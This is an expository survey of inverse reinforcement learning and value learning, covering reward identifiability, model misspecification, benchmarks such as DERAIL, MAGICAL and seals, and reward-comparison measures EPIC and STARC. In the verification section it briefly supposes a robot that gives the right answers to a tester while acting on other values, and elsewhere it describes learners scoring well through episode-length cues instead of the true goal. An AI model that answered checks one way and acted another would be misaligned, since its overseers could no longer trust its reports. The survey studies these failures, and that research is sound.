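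Watching the person in the new environment can settle the question. If the commuter moves to the rainy city and still crosses the park, −99 is wrong. Cao and colleagues showed that a program can recover the reward, up to an added constant, from demonstrations for the same reward under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. Suppose the commuter in the gate example is more impatient, with γ = 0.5. A commuter who enjoys the park gets 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 from route A and 5 from route B, and still takes A on 73% of days. One who hates the park and loves the gate gets −8 + 0.5 × 20 = 2 from route A and 5 from route B, and takes A on about 5% of days.

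Observing behaviour in two environments that look different may not be enough to identify the true reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a false reward fits the behaviour in both environments if one potential in the first and another in the second each turn the true reward into it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two or three experts who share a reward function, including two who act in the same environment and differ only in their discount rate.

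These are the most encouraging theorems in the field, but they require a lot of information. The program must know how each demonstrator discounts the future and how reliably they choose, and the demonstrators must want exactly the same thing. Two people who differ only in patience would be hard to find. Cao and colleagues also assume that the reward depends on the situation and the action, not on where the action leads. Without that assumption, changing the environment cannot remove the ambiguity from potential shaping if the discount rate stays the same, although this ambiguity does not change which behaviour is best in any of those environments.

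Observing choices in varied cities also doesn't reveal the preferences of the commuter with β = −1, because someone who prefers B and tends to choose the worse option acts just like someone who prefers A and tends to choose the better one in every city.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann studied this harder ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They call whatever turns a person's wishes into actions a "planner". Formally, it is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Choosing by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 is one planner, and using β = −1 gives another. A program that watches people observes only the policy, and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

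Any reward function can appear in such a split. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns "route A four days in five", as if from habit, fits the data whether the commuter loves A, loves B or cares about neither. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and others to show that, whatever policy a robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. If the worst mistake in a task loses 100 points, a robot that knows nothing about the planner risks losing at least 50.

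Most people would dismiss the commuter who seeks out the worse route as far-fetched. Making a program prefer simple explanations may not be enough to make it do the same, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of an object. In one such explanation, the person wants nothing and acts from habit. In another, the person earns a point for whatever they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both the reward and the rule for choosing, so the person loses a point for whatever they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

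The proof relies on the fact that applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a few lines of code. Reversing the signs of both a sensible planner and its reward function also takes very little code. A preference for simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite.

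The result depends on the programming language. In a language built for the purpose, a single character could stand for the correct explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, shifts what they will pay for goods, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is unproven and open to doubt. If the brain contains something like a planner and a set of wishes, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might be one that lists them. Even then, the proven result implies that the absurd explanations would be roughly as short as the right one.

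Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think she will win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she will lose because of his confidence. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet both fit her call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would need to know what each part of the procedure refers to, which is much harder with a brain than with labelled code. In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but they would also interpret that behaviour using assumptions about how people pursue what they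 want.

More data doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the program knows what the person would do in every situation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a similar point in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He grants the program unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks only for a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. To do better than a perfect imitator, the program has to know which of the person's actions are mistakes, and the table doesn't show which ones are.

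These arguments rule out learning values without any assumptions about how people choose. Inverse reinforcement learning makes such assumptions. For example, requiring β to be positive excludes the commuter who seeks out the worse route. One can therefore accept the theorem and still pursue value learning, provided that roughly true assumptions about people lead to roughly correct values.

### Wrong models of how people choose

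Researchers call a mismatch between how people choose and how the algorithm assumes they choose misspecification. Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes people know the opening hours may infer that they wanted a walk. When someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, the program infers that they wanted to reset it. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

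The program can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. If it assumes the commuter could have taken a train when there is no station nearby, it will infer that the commuter dislikes trains. Even deciding what counts as an action takes a theory of the mind. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on mental processes the video does not show.

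Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example concerns procrastination. Someone has nine days to write a paper. The work costs 1 point, and finishing the paper brings a reward R, less a tiny amount for each day of delay. A rational person does the work on the first day if R is large enough to justify it, and otherwise never does it. This person waits until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans gave this record to a program that assumed people choose optimally, with some random noise. After six days of waiting, the program assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. Once the person wrote it, the program attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started.

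Another model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people weigh immediate costs so heavily that they keep putting off what they intend to do. This model never assigned a high probability to the conclusion that the person did not care. The model that left out procrastination was less accurate, and for most of the nine days each new observation raised the probability it assigned to the wrong answer. A robot that relied on that probability would have had no warning of the error.

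Long-term plans also make values hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A program that models the plan could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would put its score below 99%. If developers choose between the two programs by accuracy, they may choose the one that has the person's values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to reply that, in real life, the way someone studies would show that they were working towards an exam. But they point out that models of an underlying mechanism have predicted less accurately than cruder models before. Language models that built in the tree structure of grammar, for instance, predicted the next word less well than ones that ignored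 it. The available data can also leave out the goal. An internet company may have a record of the evenings a student spent reading course notes, but no record of the exam or the job that followed.

Such cases show that a wrong model can mislead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied mathematically how wrong it has to be. They measured the error in a learned reward on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. The scale ignores harmless changes such as rescaling. An error in β is harmless for Boltzmann-rational behaviour, as the change from 1.39 to 0.69 suggests. But an error in the discount rate or in the program's model of where actions lead, however small, can produce an error of 0.5, at which the learned reward is nearly unrelated to the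 true one.

The commuter example shows how such small errors can matter. Suppose the program uses γ = 0.9 and explains the trips through the park by a reward of −899 for the park and 1,010 for arriving through the gate. Route A totals −899 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 10, against 9 for route B, so these rewards fit the trips. If the commuter's real discount rate is 0.89, the same rewards give −0.1 for route A and 8.9 for route B, and a robot that plans with them will send the commuter by the main road. Or suppose the program infers rewards of 101 points for a dry park and −99 for a wet one, assuming that half of all mornings are wet. If the true figure is 51%, the park's average value drops from 1 to −1.

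Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. With β = 1, a commuter who prefers route A by 0.01 of a point takes it on 50.25% of days, and one who prefers route B by the same amount takes route A on 49.75%. No realistic record would separate the two. The resulting error about the commuter's preference can be much larger than 0.01 of a point, because the same behaviour also fits someone with β = 0.001 who prefers route A by 10 points and chooses almost at random.

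Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about real people. Their theorems concern the worst case, so a method fails their test if the program could confuse just one pair of reward functions, even if it would do well on almost every other pair. A program designed to favour small, simple rewards would not explain a walk through a park with rewards of −899 and 1,010. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of permitted reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true one remains in the set.

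Experiments have given somewhat milder results. Skalse and Abate's longer work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a study by Chan and others that used many models of behaviour from psychology. A wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. The theorems allow for this to be the usual case. However, Freedman and others found that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. A false account of the demonstrator's motives matters less to a designer who, like Abbeel and Ng, only wants a robot to imitate a skill.

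### Modelling people's mistakes

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two main ways researchers have tried to reduce misspecification, by adding detail to the model of human choice by hand and by learning the model from data. Evans and others have added hyperbolic discounting, and Singh and others have allowed for people who avoid or seek risk. Each addition corrects a bias that psychologists have already described. It does little for biases that nobody has noticed, and a program that allows for many biases at once has more ways to mistake a real preference for a bias.

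To learn the bias from data, a program has to find the planner and the reward together, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem seems to rule out unless the program has extra information. For example, it could watch someone perform tasks whose goal it already knows, such as a game with a published scoring rule, and learn about their planner from any departures from the best play. It could then use that planner to interpret tasks whose goal it doesn't know. Alternatively, it could start from a planner that chooses well with some noise, and adjust it to fit the behaviour. In 2019, Rohin Shah and others tested whether a program could learn biases, in a separate study from the one about vases. Skalse and Abate describe the method as learning the planner and the reward in two steps, and report that the study concluded it faces significant practical challenges. The approach also relies on people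 making the same kinds of mistake whether or not the program knows the goal, but someone who plans well in a board game may still procrastinate over a paper.

A third approach uses differences between people. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that everyone in a group is trying to do the same task, with varying skill. Demonstrator i acts on the weights θ + bᵢ, where θ describes the true reward and bᵢ is that person's bias, and chooses with precision βᵢ. The program estimates θ, bᵢ and βᵢ together. When it updates θ, it gives more weight to people who choose precisely, so a careless demonstrator has less influence than in methods that treat all demonstrations alike. They report that the method learns effective policies from both simulated and human demonstrations of varying skill.

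According to their own analysis, the true θ is among the best-fitting answers but is not the only one. Suppose three commuters act as if route A were better by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points. The true difference, θ, may be 1.0, with biases of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. It may equally be −1.0, with biases of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, because only the sum of θ and each bias affects behaviour. A program can pick the first answer by assuming that biases are small or cancel out across people. That assumption is plausible for clumsy steering but much less so for procrastination. If everyone in the group makes the same mistake, the program will treat it as a preference.

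Armstrong and Mindermann propose stating such assumptions openly. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, even though people also see only behaviour. People must therefore share some beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and these beliefs can't have come only from observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that building a small set of them into a program would let it infer the rest from data.

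Finding that set is difficult because the agreement has limits. In one cited study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of decision theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If a program watches someone choose between such gambles, it has to treat their choices either as a mistake or as a sign of how much they value certainty. Its designers would have to decide which in advance, and they could not check that decision by recording more of the person's choices.

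## Benchmarks in which the true reward is known

Researchers can check a program's inferences about goals when the demonstrator is another program whose reward function they know. In the standard test, they train an expert by reinforcement learning on a task with a known reward function, record its behaviour, and give the learner the recordings with the rewards removed. They then let the learner act and score it by the true reward. They commonly scale the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. For example, if the reward is the number of grams of dust collected, and the random policy collects 10, the expert 48 and the learner 29, the learner scores (29 − 10) / (48 − 10) = 0.5.

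Such an expert makes few of the mistakes that people make, so a high score is weak evidence that a method could infer people's values. A low score is stronger evidence that it couldn't, because a method that can't learn from near-perfect behaviour is unlikely to do better with people.

Garriga-Alonso, Osika and colleagues made an early attempt to standardise the procedure with *irl-benchmark*, a software library. It has two FrozenLake mazes, in which an agent must cross a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent may slide in a direction it did not choose. A script generates the expert's demonstrations, and users can compare four algorithms: two versions of Abbeel and Ng's method, plus maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy. The developers write in the documentation that papers on the subject often left out the demonstrations, which made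 results hard to reproduce, and that "no one is really sure what the state of the art currently is". The metrics section on the project's front page is empty, and later work has shown that choosing the metric is a large part of the problem.

### Environments that give the goal away

Simulated robots and video games are harder tests than a small maze, but many of them reveal part of the true reward by ending a run early when the agent fails. Suppose a cleaning robot's run lasts up to 100 steps but ends early if the robot falls down the stairs. A learner that has concluded only that every step is worth 1 point will avoid the stairs to make the run last. It wanders for 100 steps and picks up a fair amount of dust, while a random policy falls after 20 and picks up little, so the learner gets a respectable score without having learned anything about dust.

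The standard versions of several simulated walking robots have this flaw, because a run ends when the robot falls over. Many Atari games end when the player runs out of lives, and a player who survives longer usually has more chances to score. (Many also show the score on the screen, so a learner can read the reward the experimenters meant to hide.) *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) cites earlier work which found that a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often enough to imitate an expert in standard tasks.

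A learner can end up with such a reward by accident because of how it is programmed. In adversarial imitation, the policy's reward depends on D, the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert. A programmer can define the reward as −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or as log D, which is never positive. Many programs also assign a value of zero to the end of a run. The first formula then encourages the policy to prolong the run, while the second encourages it to end the run as soon as it can.

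In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tiny environments to detect this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two situations for up to ten steps, or move to a third and end the run. Each step earns 1 point in the first environment and loses 1 point in the second. They ran three published implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert when the right choice was to carry on, but did worse than random when the right choice was to stop. The third did the reverse. Someone who tested any of them only on a robot that must not fall, or only on a maze where the run ends at the goal, might have credited the algorithm with a skill it didn't have.

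The "seals" environments, whose name stands for a suite of environments for algorithms that learn specifications, remove the clue by making every run equally long. A robot that falls over stays on the floor until time is up. If a run always lasts T steps, a constant reward c gives every policy the same total,

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹),

so it offers no reason to prefer standing to lying down. The simulated robots in the suite also always report their position, which a learned reward needs if it is to measure how far the robot has travelled.

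In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) used five of these robots to check a library of seven learning algorithms against earlier results. The table converts their average returns into percentages, with random behaviour at 0 and the expert at 100. A figure above 100 means the learner earned more reward than the expert. Each average covers five training runs.

| Robot | GAIL | AIRL | Behavioural cloning | DAgger |
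|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 90 | 9 | 84 | 97 |
| Half Cheetah | 88 | 99 | 99 | 119 |
| Hopper | 101 | 102 | 86 | 19 |
| Swimmer | 99 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| Walker | 99 | 28 | 94 | 100 |

The good results originally reported for AIRL on the Ant used a customised version, and the original tests did not include the Walker. The low figures may therefore reflect the algorithm rather than a bug. The results for behavioural cloning matter more for value learning. Cloning has no reward function, yet it reached between 84% and 99% of the expert's performance. This suggests that a learner can score well on these tasks without modelling what the expert was trying to do.

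Equal run lengths don't help if a policy can do well just by copying the recordings. Shin and colleagues examined tests in which the learner trains only on stored data, with no practice in the environment. They replaced every reward in the data with zero or another constant and trained policies as usual. In many of the tasks, these policies did about as well as those trained with the true rewards, and sometimes better. When most of the recordings show competent behaviour, a policy that stays close to them will be competent whatever the rewards are. Shin and colleagues recommend keeping only tasks where a trivial reward makes performance clearly worse, which tends to happen when the data are very varied or come from several tasks. One of their own tasks requires anticlockwise laps of a maze, using recordings of a robot moving between random points. Copying the recordings isn't enough because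 none of them contains a full lap.

### Tasks that isolate one weakness

A low score on a complicated task can have many causes. A learner that fails on the frozen lake may have mishandled the slippery ice, had too few demonstrations, or contained a bug. Freire and colleagues therefore designed DERAIL as a set of small tasks that each test one thing, much as programmers test parts of a program separately. They ran every algorithm 15 times on each task, with plentiful expert demonstrations and mostly default settings.

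One task isolates the effect of chance. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 point by a safe route of two steps, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a place worth −100. As theory predicts, maximum causal entropy IRL did well and the older maximum entropy IRL did badly. The older method scores whole paths, so it can rate the shortcut as excellent when it happens to reach the goal, as if the demonstrator could choose the outcome.

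Another task tests the learner in a situation that the demonstrations don't cover. The expert makes two left-or-right choices and ends at one of four places, worth 1, −1, −1 and 2 points from left to right. It always goes right twice and collects 2 points. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where it can go left for 1 point or right for −1. The demonstrations contain no information about either place, so the learner can't work out from them which is better. Methods that assigned rewards to actions did worse than random because they had learned that going right was good.

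The only algorithm that succeeded learns from comparisons. It shows a judge pairs of short recordings of its own behaviour, the judge picks the better recording in each pair, and the algorithm fits a reward function to those choices. In DERAIL, the judge was a program with access to the true reward. Because the recordings came from the learner's starting point, the comparisons covered the two places that mattered.

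The same algorithm did poorly on a path of ten two-way choices, where one wrong turn leads to a dead end and only the complete path earns a point. An agent choosing at random completes it once in 1,024 attempts. The judge can't express a preference for success until the learner has succeeded by chance, and by then the policy may have learned to avoid unfamiliar places. Methods with demonstrations followed the expert. Freire and colleagues modified the algorithm so that the learner acted at random 10% of the time when it produced recordings for comparison. The modified version matched or beat the original's scores on every task.

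Behavioural cloning either nearly matched the expert or did little better than chance. It picked out the two useful numbers from among 20 that were noise, and found its way across a large grid from positions it had never seen. But it failed to sort a list of four numbers or follow a curve whose shape changed with every run. Freire and colleagues suspect that methods which infer a reward cope better with unfamiliar situations because they are built to look for goal-directed behaviour. On the curve task, though, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert and another did worse than random, so an algorithm's published score may depend as much on the implementation as on the algorithm itself.

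### Changed scenes

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, test what happens when the scene changes after training. A simulated robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace, for example to put them in a line or group them by colour. People steered the robot to produce the demonstrations, but the designers wrote the scoring rule for each task, so the goal is known as exactly as in the other tests. The score runs from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect demonstrator.

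All ten demonstrations of a task start from the same arrangement of the workspace. Toyer and colleagues then vary the blocks' positions, colours, shapes or number, or the friction and motor strength, first one at a time and then all together. Every run of a task has the same length, so a learner can't infer the goal from when a run ends.

Averaged over all tasks, GAIL scored 0.72 in the original arrangement and 0.69 when the objects moved by at most 5% of the possible range. New shapes lowered its score to 0.60, new colours to 0.27, and a completely new layout to 0.22. Behavioural cloning scored 0.64 in the original arrangement, 0.39 with new colours and 0.14 with a new layout. On all but the two simplest tasks, scores fell almost to zero with a new layout. In one task, the robot has to push out the single block that does not match the colour of its region. The trained robot drove along much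 the same arc wherever it or the block started. In other tasks, robots froze or set off in the wrong direction when a familiar block appeared in another colour.

Toyer and colleagues chose the starting arrangements so that a person could work out the goal from a handful of demonstrations. But ten demonstrations from one arrangement fit "drive along this arc" just as well as "remove the odd block out", and the algorithms lacked the assumptions that lead people to reject the first explanation. A study they cite found that 14-month-old infants already transfer an action to objects of a different colour or shape.

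The usual remedies helped little. Randomly shifting, rotating and recolouring the images during training raised cloning's score from 0.55 to 0.64 in the original arrangement, but only from 0.12 to 0.14 in new layouts. Training GAIL on all the tasks at once roughly halved its original score, to 0.37. These figures date from 2020 and come from networks that learned each skill from very little data. Large pretrained robot models start with far more knowledge of colours and shapes, so the scores are a poor guide to how they would perform. The results also don't show whether an inferred reward function would work better after the changes than a copied policy, because Toyer and colleagues could not get apprenticeship learning to work on most of the tasks.

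### Inferring what the demonstrator avoids

Some of the things people want are limits on how a task may be done, such as leaving a vase alone. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a program can infer such a limit from demonstrations. We can't tell from demonstrations alone whether an expert who avoids a place dislikes it or is forbidden to enter it, so the benchmark gives the learner the rest of the reward function.

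The experts learn under a known constraint. A simulated cheetah, for example, earns points for distance and finds it easier to run backwards, but must not go more than 3 units behind its starting line. In a driving task based on recordings of real German motorways, the car must either stay below 40 metres per second or keep at least 20 metres from other cars. Liu and colleagues discard recordings in which the expert breaks the rule. They also train an agent that doesn't know the rule and confirm that it breaks the rule to earn more. Otherwise, a learner could get credit for inferring a limit that it respected by accident.

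They report two scores: how often the learner breaks the rule, and how much reward it collects before doing so. Both are necessary because a method can break the rule less often but drive much worse. On the motorway with the speed limit, a method modelled on GAIL broke the rule in 14% of runs and earned −19.3 points on average, while Liu and colleagues' own method broke it in 24% and earned −0.9. With the distance rule, the GAIL-based method broke the rule in 19% of runs and earned −17.0 points, compared with 31% and 4.6 points for Liu and colleagues' method.

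No method did well on every task. On a pendulum task that gave more reward for swinging towards the forbidden side, the four methods broke the rule in 39%, 58%, 73% and 100% of runs. Violations also rose when Liu and colleagues left some of the expert's violations in the demonstrations, as recordings of human drivers would. These learners already knew the reward and had only one rule to find, so a robot that has to learn what to do as well as what to avoid has a harder problem.

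### Scoring the reward function itself

Most of these results are scores for behaviour, and behaviour can be perfect in one environment even if the learned reward function is wrong. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a correct reward function can also get a low score if reinforcement learning fails to find a good policy for it.

A stricter test is to discard the learner's policy, train a new one from scratch on the learned reward, and score the new policy, preferably in a changed environment. This can expose errors that did not show up with the original policy. But each environment requires a full training run, and the test covers only the environments that the evaluators think to try.

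Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the learned reward function with the true one directly, without training anything. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because potential shaping and rescaling can make equivalent reward functions look very different. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), deals with this in two steps. The first replaces each reward function R with

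C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over situations S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. Suppose that shaping has raised the potential of the park by 10. Every step out of the park then earns 10 less. The average reward for leaving the park is also 10 lower, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The other terms do the same for arrivals and remove any constant.

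The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of possible steps, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 if ρ = 1, √0.25 = 0.5 if ρ = 0.5, and 1 if ρ = −1. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. The commuter who enjoys the park and the one who hates it but loves the gate have reward functions that differ only by shaping, so the distance between those functions is 0.

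A small distance D limits the regret from following the learned reward, even in environments where actions have different consequences, but the limit is loose. It is 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the typical size of a single reward and K allows for steps that the sample under-represents. With γ = 0.99, D = 0.07 and K at its minimum of 1, the limit is 112‖R‖, which is more than the discounted total of 100‖R‖ that an agent would get from receiving a reward of size ‖R‖ at every step for ever.

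Gleave and colleagues compared all three kinds of score on a task from the original AIRL paper, in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives average returns under the true reward, and numbers nearer zero are better. The retrained policies learned from scratch on each reward function, first in the original maze and then in one with the wall moved.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from the truth | Policy learned along with the reward | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, wall moved |
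|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, situations only | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, situations and actions | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did as well as any in the table. But its reward functions were useless for training a new policy, even in the maze where AIRL had learned them. Gleave and colleagues infer that the rewards were reasonable along the paths the original policy took and wrong elsewhere. In theory, the version of AIRL that uses only situations should transfer best, so its failure casts some doubt on the claim that AIRL recovers reusable goals, although other implementations might do better. EPIC detected the problem without any retraining. The retraining results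 are also somewhat noisy, since the reward learned from comparisons did better than the true one after the wall moved.

EPIC's distance depends on which steps are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matches the true one everywhere except near a distant "mirage", where it gives more reward than at the goal. The distance was only 0.017 with a sample from a random policy and practically zero with one from an expert, because neither policy often went near the mirage. A mixture of the two reached it more often and gave 0.397. Sampling more widely also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward function on steps unlike any in its training data, where its outputs are inaccurate.

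### What STARC corrected

EPIC also does not correct for a second kind of harmless difference, in which reward is shifted between the possible outcomes of one action. In a version of the commuter example, half of all mornings are wet, the reward depends only on where a step leads, and work is worth 10. The distance is computed with equal weight on five situations: home, the dry park, the wet park, the main road and work. A park worth 1 in any weather leads to the same choices as a park worth 101 when dry and −99 when wet, since both average 1, yet the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is about 0.69. Changing the second park's values to 99 when dry and −101 when wet lowers its average to −1, so the commuter would take the main road instead. The EPIC distance between the second reward function and this changed version is only about 0.008, because the difference that decides the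 route is small compared with the variation between dry and wet mornings.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) removes both kinds of harmless difference before measuring the distance between two reward functions. One version of the method first averages each function's reward over the outcomes of each action, weighted by their probabilities in the environment. It then corrects for shaping, divides the result by its overall size and takes the distance between the two results. In the example, the first pair would be at distance 0, and the second pair, which rank the routes in opposite order, would be as far apart as possible.

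A small STARC distance provably guarantees that worst-case regret is low relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and a large distance guarantees that it is high. EPIC has neither guarantee. Its limit on regret grows with the size of the rewards, which in the weather example is about a hundred times what is at stake in the choice of route. The proofs apply to environments with a finite number of situations and actions.

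However, a STARC distance applies only to one environment. If the commuter moves to the city where it rains every morning, someone has to recompute the distance for the new weather. EPIC makes no assumption about the weather, so it treats the first pair as different from the start. This can be useful to a designer who doesn't know where a robot will end up.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. STARC's was moderately higher, at 0.856, or 0.873 with a different way of measuring size. On a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, they got 0.90 for two equivalent reward functions and 1.71 for two exact opposites. The estimates ranked five reward functions correctly, but the 0.90 alone could not have shown that the first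 pair was equivalent.

Research was still building on EPIC in 2025, when *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* examined how to compare rewards using data that include few of the possible steps. Researchers also still score behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani, whose 2025 method estimates each demonstrator's skill, report how well the learned policies perform. The vision-language-action models that Gammelli and colleagues described in 2026 contain no learned reward function, so developers cannot apply either distance to them and can test only their behaviour.

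### Testing a finished agent

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask how few questions it would take to establish that a robot will act well by its buyer's standards. They compare this to a driving test. The buyer may not care which algorithm trained the robot or how close its reward function is to anyone else's. Brown, Schneider and colleagues call a policy ε-value aligned in an environment if, from every situation, its expected total reward by the human's standards is within ε of the best possible. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

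In the flat where 2 of the 50 grams of dust are behind the vase, the owner values dust at 1 point per gram and a broken vase at −100, while the robot values them at d and v. The robot will leave the vase alone if 48d > 50d + v, which means v < −2d. The owner can check this by asking whether the robot would rather have 48 grams and a whole vase or 50 grams and a broken one, and can ask a second question to check that it prefers more dust to less. A robot with d = 1 and v = −3 passes both checks and behaves perfectly in this flat, although its v is far from the owner's −100.

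With more features and situations, each choice that the human's best policy makes adds another inequality of this kind. Brown and colleagues prove that a robot whose weights satisfy all these inequalities is exactly aligned in that environment. The tester can check this by asking the robot for its weights, sample rewards, the values of situations and actions, or preferences between courses of action. Asking only what the robot would do is not enough to establish exact alignment.

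Suppose that in another flat, 5 of the 50 grams are behind the vase. Under its own reward function, the robot that passed would get 45 points for leaving the vase and 50 − 3 = 47 for breaking it, so it would break the vase, at a regret of 95 under the owner's reward function. Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can design the environments needs only two to verify alignment across an infinite family of them.

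These results assume that the robot acts rationally on a reward function built from features it shares with the human. The tester must also be able to trust the robot's answers, since a robot that gave the right answers but acted on other values would pass. The simplest version also assumes that the human can write down their reward function. Because most people can't, Brown and colleagues suggest inferring it from the person's preferences and generating the test from the result. Any mistake in the inference then becomes a mistake in the test.

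## Benchmarks with human players and human judges

A benchmark can test how a learner handles people's mistakes only if people supply the demonstrations. Video games let people do this while keeping the scoring exact, because experimenters can ask players to raise a number that the game computes. A participant in an AI alignment discussion on an online forum proposed a minimal value learning benchmark that uses video games in this way.

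In the proposal, people try to get the highest score they can in a game they have never played before, while a computer records what they see and which buttons they press. The learner receives the recordings without the scores. It may then practise the game without being told its score, which the designers should preferably also remove from the screen. Learners compete on their final score, and everyone follows the same written rules.

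The players have to try hard but play badly. If they weren't trying, the score wouldn't be their goal, and if they played well, a learner could succeed by copying them. Suppose that in a game about shooting aliens, random button presses earn 100 points, beginners average 300 and good players reach 2,000. A perfect copy of the beginners would score about 300. A learner that works out that the beginners are trying to shoot the aliens but keep missing can practise shooting and might reach 1,500.

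A small improvement on the beginners would be weaker evidence. If ten beginners each make different mistakes, a program that always does what most of them would do can beat all ten without having learned the goal. An agent that only tries to stay alive may also outlast a beginner and pick up points, as it can in many of the tests with programmed experts. The designers could measure how much of the 1,500 comes from such luck by running the same learner with a constant reward, as Shin and colleagues did with stored data.

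The proposer also wanted to measure what happens when a learner pursues a proxy, something that usually accompanies the players' goal. If beginners fire constantly because they are nervous, a learner might conclude that they like firing, and shoot at the sky until it runs out of ammunition. The experimenters could then measure how much its score dropped. The proposer argued that on most written tasks, by contrast, a program could invent plausible nonsense about the consequences of its actions and nobody would know.

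### Recordings of people playing Atari

The proposer acknowledged that some researchers already test inverse reinforcement learning in a similar way, with another program as the demonstrator, but said the details aren't standardised. Another participant replied that every paper on such algorithms for video games follows the proposed procedure, at least with trained programs as demonstrators. The participant added that two public Atari datasets, Atari-HEAD and CrowdPlay, already contain data from human players.

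*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) describes 117 hours of play by four people in 20 games. The data include nearly eight million actions, the points earned at each frame, and the players' eye movements. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key. Players could hold the key down to play continuously at 20 frames per second, a third of the usual speed.

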